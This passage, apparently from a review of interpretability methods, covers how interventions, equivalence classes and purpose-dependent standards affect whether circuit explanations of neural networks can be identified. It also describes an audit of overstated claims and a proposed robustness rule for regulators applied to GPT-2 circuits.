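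Méloux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Méloux and colleagues recommend richer interventions when a network has several sufficient routes, and a narrower class of allowed explanations when too many fit the data. Narrowing the class is sometimes unavoidable, because an unrestricted alignment map can match a network to almost any algorithm, but researchers should then report the restriction as an assumption.

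A third position is that researchers should accept that several explanations may remain and report all of them. Joshi and colleagues want each paper to state the quantity it estimates, the interventions it uses, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. They don't think this means giving up on the truth. Méloux and colleagues add that even someone who believes a network follows one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

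Papers are often worded more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could think about half the claims meant more than the experiments had established. A typical example is writing "the circuit", which implies that there is only one, after finding a circuit. The auditors had to assign a causal meaning to verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use more loosely, so the audit measures how many claims could be misread, not how many results are false.

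How far to narrow the class of explanations depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require identifying only the right subspace, while editing a piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements within it. Two explanations that differ only in how they divide a subspace would then be equivalent for steering but not for editing.

Mahale proposes a numerical rule for regulators. An analyst lists every defensible combination of settings and reports the share that supports the most common statement. GPT-2's circuits reached 41.1%, well below the 80% required by even the most lenient threshold in the study. The rule is easy to apply, but it treats the analyses as independent, so adding ten minor variants of one method would raise the share supporting whatever that method tends to find.
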